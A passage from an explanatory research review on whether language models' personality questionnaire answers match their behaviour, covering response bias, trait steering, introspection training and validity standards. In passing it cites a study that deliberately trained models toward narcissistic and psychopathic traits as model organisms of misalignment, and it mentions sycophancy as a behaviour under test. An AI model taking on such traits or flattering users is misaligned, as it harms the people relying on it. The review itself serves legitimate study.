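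Unsuitable tasks plausibly explain some of the early failures. Chatbots seldom play card games, and the expected link between agreeableness and sycophancy comes from research on people. Everyday requests avoid these objections, but models' responses to them also showed little agreement with their questionnaire scores. However, Contreras used only twenty prompts, a small sample of what an assistant does, and adapted them from a set written before the five factors were known. Better coverage might raise the correlations somewhat, but it is unlikely to make guardedness scores predict behavior, because people could already rate guardedness fairly reliably from the existing responses.

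Guardedness also allows a rough estimate of how little the self-reports contain. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.62, and the upper limit of their correlation with the self-reports was 0.16. If the ratings measure how guarded the models really are, the share of variance in the self-reports that reflects actual guardedness is at most about

(0.16 / √0.62)² = 0.04

or 4%. Something else must account for nearly all the differences in how guarded the models say they are.

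Training may explain why questionnaire scores and behavior differ, since it teaches a model how to talk about itself without necessarily making those descriptions accurate. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised prosocial questionnaire scores in 11 of 12 comparisons, but raised the probability of the corresponding replies in only seven. Tuning changed the replies in similar ways across the four pairs, but those changes were almost unrelated to the changes in the questionnaire answers. These comparisons concern values such as benevolence, so they are indirect evidence about the Big Five.

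Contreras suggests that training leads models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how cautiously they behave. If training raised every model's score equally, the models' order would stay the same, so this effect alone cannot explain the weak correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 also doesn't fit the suggestion, since it described itself as unusually unguarded. Developers may instead train their models to describe themselves differently, with some emphasising caution and others a willingness to help.

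The remaining possibility is that no common disposition underlies both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour, though models could still have dispositions. People and AI judges largely agreed about which of Contreras's models were more guarded or bold, so the models do seem to behave in recognisable ways, at least on those prompts. Steering experiments also show that some changes inside a model affect both its self-descriptions and its behaviour on other tasks, so the two are not always separate.

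A model's self-reports may not share a common source. Besides the rating items, Contreras used 60 items that described a situation and asked the model to choose one of four responses. Both formats covered the same 12 topics, but the models' scores on one were unrelated to their scores on the other, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's rating of its own caution, for example, did not predict which responses it would choose on the situation items.

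## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

A model's questionnaire scores usually fit several explanations. To choose between them, researchers need tests for which the explanations predict different results. The table lists five such tests. "Representation only" means that the model can portray people's traits without having them itself.

| Test | Stable disposition | Response bias | Structure from language | Representation only |
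|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items for which meaning and human correlation diverge | Answers go together where the model's own behaviours do | Answers go together whatever the items are about | Answers follow similar meanings and relationships described in text | As for language, mainly when the model plays a person |
| Half the items reversed | Forward and reverse answers move in opposite directions | They move in the same direction | Opposite directions, if a persona supplies differences | Opposite directions, if a persona supplies differences |
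| Training to a known disposition | Scores follow the trained level on unseen items | Scores ignore the trained level | Scores follow only if the training text describes the trait | Scores follow for a character in the prompt, not for the default assistant |
| Checkpoints from base to tuned model | Scores and behaviour change at the same stages | The habit of agreeing changes | The base model already relates the items correctly | Trait directions can sharpen while default behaviour stays the same |
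| Suppressing a trait direction | Answers and behaviour weaken together | Answers hardly change | Answers change, behaviour does not | Portrayals of characters change, default behaviour does not |

Several accounts could be partly true of the same model, and no single row of the table distinguishes all four. The accounts based on language and representation are especially close, because a model presumably learns its representations of traits from text.

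### Items for which meaning and human correlation diverge

"Is talkative" and "is outgoing, sociable" are similar in meaning and also correlate in people, so they cannot show which of the two a model is following. A better set would include pairs that are similar in meaning but weakly correlated in people, and pairs with the opposite combination. Researchers could then fit

model correlation = a + b × (similarity of meaning) + c × (human correlation)

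A large b would support the narrow language view, while a large c would mean that the model has information about people that the wording does not contain.

Familiar questionnaires suit this test poorly because the two predictors overlap. If they correlate at r, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). Shweder and D'Andrade found a correlation of 0.75 between meaning and ratings from memory. At that value the factor is 2.3, so a researcher would need more than twice as many pairs for the same precision. Embeddings also show the overlap. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared embeddings of established items with embeddings of trait and value definitions, and the closest definition was the right one for 77% to 81% of items. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings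 do this about as well as human data.

*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) provides some evidence on diverging pairs, although the study had another purpose. It compared correlations in the answers of simulated people with those in real people. Of 16 pairs of constructs, 13 kept their human correlation in Gemini 3.5 Flash, 11 in Claude Sonnet 5 and 10 in DeepSeek V4-Pro. But two tests of reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer, correlated at 0.36 in people and at 0.88 to 0.97 in the simulations where scores on them varied. Conscientiousness and extraversion, which have little meaning in common, correlated at 0.18 in people and at about zero in Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

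Both errors are in the direction the language view predicts, though noise in people's scores may explain part of the gap for the reflection tests.

Rewording a questionnaire can at least rule out memory of particular sentences as an explanation. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* describes a questionnaire with two 24-item scales, one covering distress, loss of control and personal flaws, and the other covering warmth, absorption and meaning. The researchers wrote three versions of each scale with no shared text and gave them to 41 models. Scores for the same scale correlated at 0.84 across versions, compared with 0.27 for different scales. The versions still share their meaning, so this result does not count against the language view.

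Human correlations are the wrong standard for testing whether a model has a disposition of its own, because caution and wordiness might go together in models for reasons that don't apply to people. The equation therefore needs a third predictor, how strongly the two behaviours correlate across models. Only a clear effect of that predictor would favour a disposition. Measuring the correlation would take large samples of behaviour like the one Contreras collected.

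### Reversed items and repeated ratings

Reversing half the items separates response bias from the other three accounts, and Meyer and colleagues have already done this with 56 models. The same method works for lottery choices if the risky option is labeled B in one problem and A in another. A risk-seeking model would switch letters, while a model biased toward the letter B would choose B both times.

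Questionnaires written for language models don't always meet this standard. In the two-scale questionnaire, only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed. By the formula for average covariance, 44% of the bias variance, or (1 − 2 × 4/24)², then adds to a scale's apparent consistency. Raw scores correlated with yea-saying at about 0.6. In a larger sample of models, the two scales correlated at 0.36, but this fell to 0.03 when the researchers controlled for agreement with pairs of opposite statements. That control is rough because it used only four items.

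Kriegmair and Wulff's word-rating study, *Machine individuality*, separates bias from other differences without reversed items. It splits each rating into the word's average rating across models, the model's general bias, the model's deviation on that particular word, and noise. Each model rated every word five times, so the researchers could tell consistent deviations from noise. For example, if a model's ratings are half a point above the cross-model average overall, but its rating of "thunder" is a full point above in all five repetitions, half a point is general bias and the other half is specific to "thunder".

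In 74.9 million ratings on 14 scales, the model-specific part accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for ratings of how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for ratings of how masculine or feminine it is. In simulated data with no model-specific part, the same analysis estimated this share at less than 0.033%, so chance does not explain the result.

A habit of favouring the ends of the scale could still make a model deviate from the consensus by different amounts for different words, because the analysis subtracts only a constant for each model. If models differed only in how far they stretched the scale, all their deviations would follow the same consensus, and a model's deviations on one scale would be predicted about equally well by its own deviations on the other 13 and by other models' deviations. In the check for coherence across scales, the model's own deviations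 explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as other models' did.

This is good evidence that models differ in more than bias and noise. But pleasantness had only two prompts and every other scale had one. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences persist when words appear in context. Two models may rate "thunder" differently because they learned different associations from text, even if they tend to act the same way.

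### Models trained to a known disposition

If researchers put a disposition into a model themselves, they know what an accurate self-report would be. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to choose between pairs of objects on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character, for example, chooses between hotels that differ in distance from the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. Each character has five hidden weights p, and the model learned to pick the option with the higher value of

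U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

where each attribute x runs from 0 to 1. The weights were random, so common sense could not reveal them, and the training data contained only choices. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute.

At an early checkpoint, the weights implied by the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but at only about 0.25 with the weights the model reported. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their weights as accurately. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reported and implied weights ended up negative.

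The model at the early checkpoint had a strong disposition but could hardly describe it, so the near-zero correlation between self-report and behaviour in Contreras's results does not rule out a disposition. When Atkinson and colleagues let the model reason before answering, however, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training, though they tried this in only one training run.

However, the preferences belonged to characters named in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a default assistant can describe its own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training models to predict their own behaviour made them better at predicting their response to a single prompt, but did not improve their knowledge of their general dispositions in any of four model families.

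Other researchers have trained models to give particular answers. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT, Gemini and Llama models on high-scoring answers to questionnaires for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, and trained matching models on the opposite answers to the same items. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) likewise reports effects that go beyond the trained outputs. Such designs can show that answers and behaviour are linked, but a model's answers to a questionnaire can't serve as a test once researchers have trained it on that questionnaire.

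For the Big Five, a cleaner design would train copies of one model on behaviour alone, for example to check their work in 20%, 50% or 80% of coding tasks. It would train other copies on stories about a careful engineer instead, then give all the copies new conscientiousness items and unrelated tasks. If the story-trained copies' conscientiousness scores rose just as much, the questionnaire would be sensitive to descriptions of the trait.

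### From base model to assistant

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* also compares 67 base models with their tuned versions. Further training raised warmth scores by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 62 of the 67 pairs. Distress scores rose by only 0.04 on average, but some pairs showed large increases and others large decreases. In the OLMo models, whose developers release checkpoints from several training stages, distress scores changed most when the models learned from example answers. Later training on preferences and rewards only refined them.

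Yea-saying cannot easily explain the rise in warmth. The warmth and distress scales have the same share of reversed items, so a stronger habit of agreeing should have raised both scores equally. Yea-saying could still have contributed if training also lowered distress scores, and such a drop is part of the theory for the larger models.

A more serious confound is that the tuned models answered in a chat format, while the researchers gave base models plain text and let them produce only numbers on the scale. The measured change therefore combines the effects of training and format. In a pilot, a base model gave usable answers in the chat format only about 5% of the time. The distress items also loaded more weakly in base models, so the two sets of distress scores are not strictly comparable. Hsu and colleagues gave base and tuned models identical plain text and still found human-like trait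 geometry mainly in the larger tuned models.

None of this work measured behaviour at the same checkpoints. After one training run, Qwen3.5-35B's distress score fell from 0.47 to 0.08, but it still agreed with statements expressing distress much more readily when answering as a typical person. The researchers leave open whether such training changes behaviour or only what a model says about itself. Running a set of ordinary tasks on the OLMo checkpoints from each stage would show whether behaviour changes when the scores do.

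### Suppressing a trait direction

Subtracting a fixed multiple of a trait direction may push one model past neutral and leave another short of it. To move a model's activation a along the direction v to a neutral position s₀, researchers can use

a′ = a − ((a · v − s₀) / |v|²) v

In the earlier two-number example, outgoing responses averaged (5, 2), reserved ones averaged (1, 3), and v was (4, −1). The midpoint, (3, 2.5), has a position of 9.5 along v, and the outgoing average has a position of 18. Since |v|² is 17, the formula subtracts (18 − 9.5)/17, or half, of v from the outgoing average, which moves it to the midpoint.

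What researchers measure afterwards matters as much as the formula. *PERSONA* (2026) found that adding the directions for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness on the BFI, but a questionnaire alone cannot show whether behaviour changed. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that directions taken from questionnaire prompts or trait descriptions may encode only how a model expresses a trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) has a useful design because it rates the model's text for the trait and also records the model's decisions, such as how many dollars it shares with another player.

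A falling score can also mean that the intervention has damaged the model. *Personality Vector* (2025) subtracted trait vectors from a model's weights, and BFI scores moved in the expected direction. But the answers began to include disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", and the researchers suspect that the model had lost some general conversational ability. Reversed items would help to detect such damage. Suppressing extraversion should lower agreement with "is talkative" and raise agreement with "is quiet", but there is no reason to expect general damage to move the two in opposite directions.

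The closest test of whether answers and behaviour change together concerns risk. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions that changed models' self-reports were geometrically distinct from those that changed their behaviour. The behavioural effects depended largely on task-specific cues, such as choosing larger quantities. This is evidence against a single general disposition underlying both, at least for risk. It is weaker evidence about the Big Five, because a general factor only partly explains risk-taking in people too. The evidence is also limited because two distinct directions could feed into the same later computation.

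Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a shared cause by training small add-ons to the 32-billion-parameter model, each for one new character, and estimating how much each part of an add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of estimates had an average cosine of 0.34 in add-ons whose reports were accurate and 0.08 in the others. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other task. The add-ons with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the effect.

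This is close to what the disposition account requires, since the same parts of the model influence both what it chooses and how it describes its choices. But the groups overlapped, so a low cosine is weak evidence about any one model. Nobody has yet run this check on the default level of a Big Five trait.

### Proposed standards of proof

Lin first circulated the dual-validity framework in June 2025. It combines two traditions, psychometrics and causal inference. Psychometrics concerns what a score means, and its evidence comes from the content of the items, the process that produces the answers, the structure of those answers, their relations to other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. Causal inference concerns whether the researcher's manipulation produced an effect, whether that effect would appear elsewhere, whether the manipulation and outcome represent the intended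 concepts, and whether the statistics are sound.

More ambitious claims need more evidence. A researcher who uses a model to classify text needs to show that the model is accurate and reliable. Someone who calls the model agreeable also needs evidence that its agreeableness score measures something in the model and does not depend on incidental features of the prompt. Using the model as a stand-in for people requires showing that its answers still match human data when the prompts are reworded. Claims about human thinking require evidence about the model's internal processes.

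Lin's examples show how easily studies can fail. In one set of moral dilemmas, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Researchers who treat 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants get confidence intervals that are far too narrow. Lin also wants reliability established first, because a measure with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate above √0.40, or 0.63, with anything. Lin's framework sets no pass mark for most kinds of evidence, so two careful readers could apply it to the same study and disagree.

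In their July 2025 call for tests designed for AI, Sühr and colleagues propose starting with how models differ in behaviour. Researchers would then define traits, write items, calibrate them on a sample of models and check them on held-out data. They also want tests that a false theory would probably fail. As a caution, they cite saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of a picture a neural network relies on. The maps looked convincing until researchers produced similar ones from networks with random weights.

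Choosing respondents for such tests is also difficult. Sühr and colleagues note that it is unclear what a representative sample of models would be, since many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a few pretrained ones.

Contreras followed much of this programme, but the resulting self-reports still hardly predicted behaviour, so writing items for AI is not enough. Better tests may have to measure something other than models' descriptions of themselves. Lin cites work by Ma and colleagues, who measured models' reactions to 5,000 neutral words and found correlations above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. However, sentiment towards words is much closer to sentiment in writing than the answer to a conscientiousness item is to careful work.

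### What no such test decides

Suppose researchers suppressed a direction for worry in a default assistant's activations, and the model stopped agreeing with "I worry about things" and stopped rechecking finished work. That would be good evidence of a disposition, but it would not show whether anything had felt worried beforehand.

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) accept this limit and treat AI systems as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that they are "psychological subjects". More tests of the same kind would not remove the limit. Atkinson and colleagues could tell accurate reports of preferences from inaccurate ones because they had created those preferences themselves. Nobody knows how to give a model an experience and confirm that it has one, so researchers have no known case against which to calibrate a test for experience.
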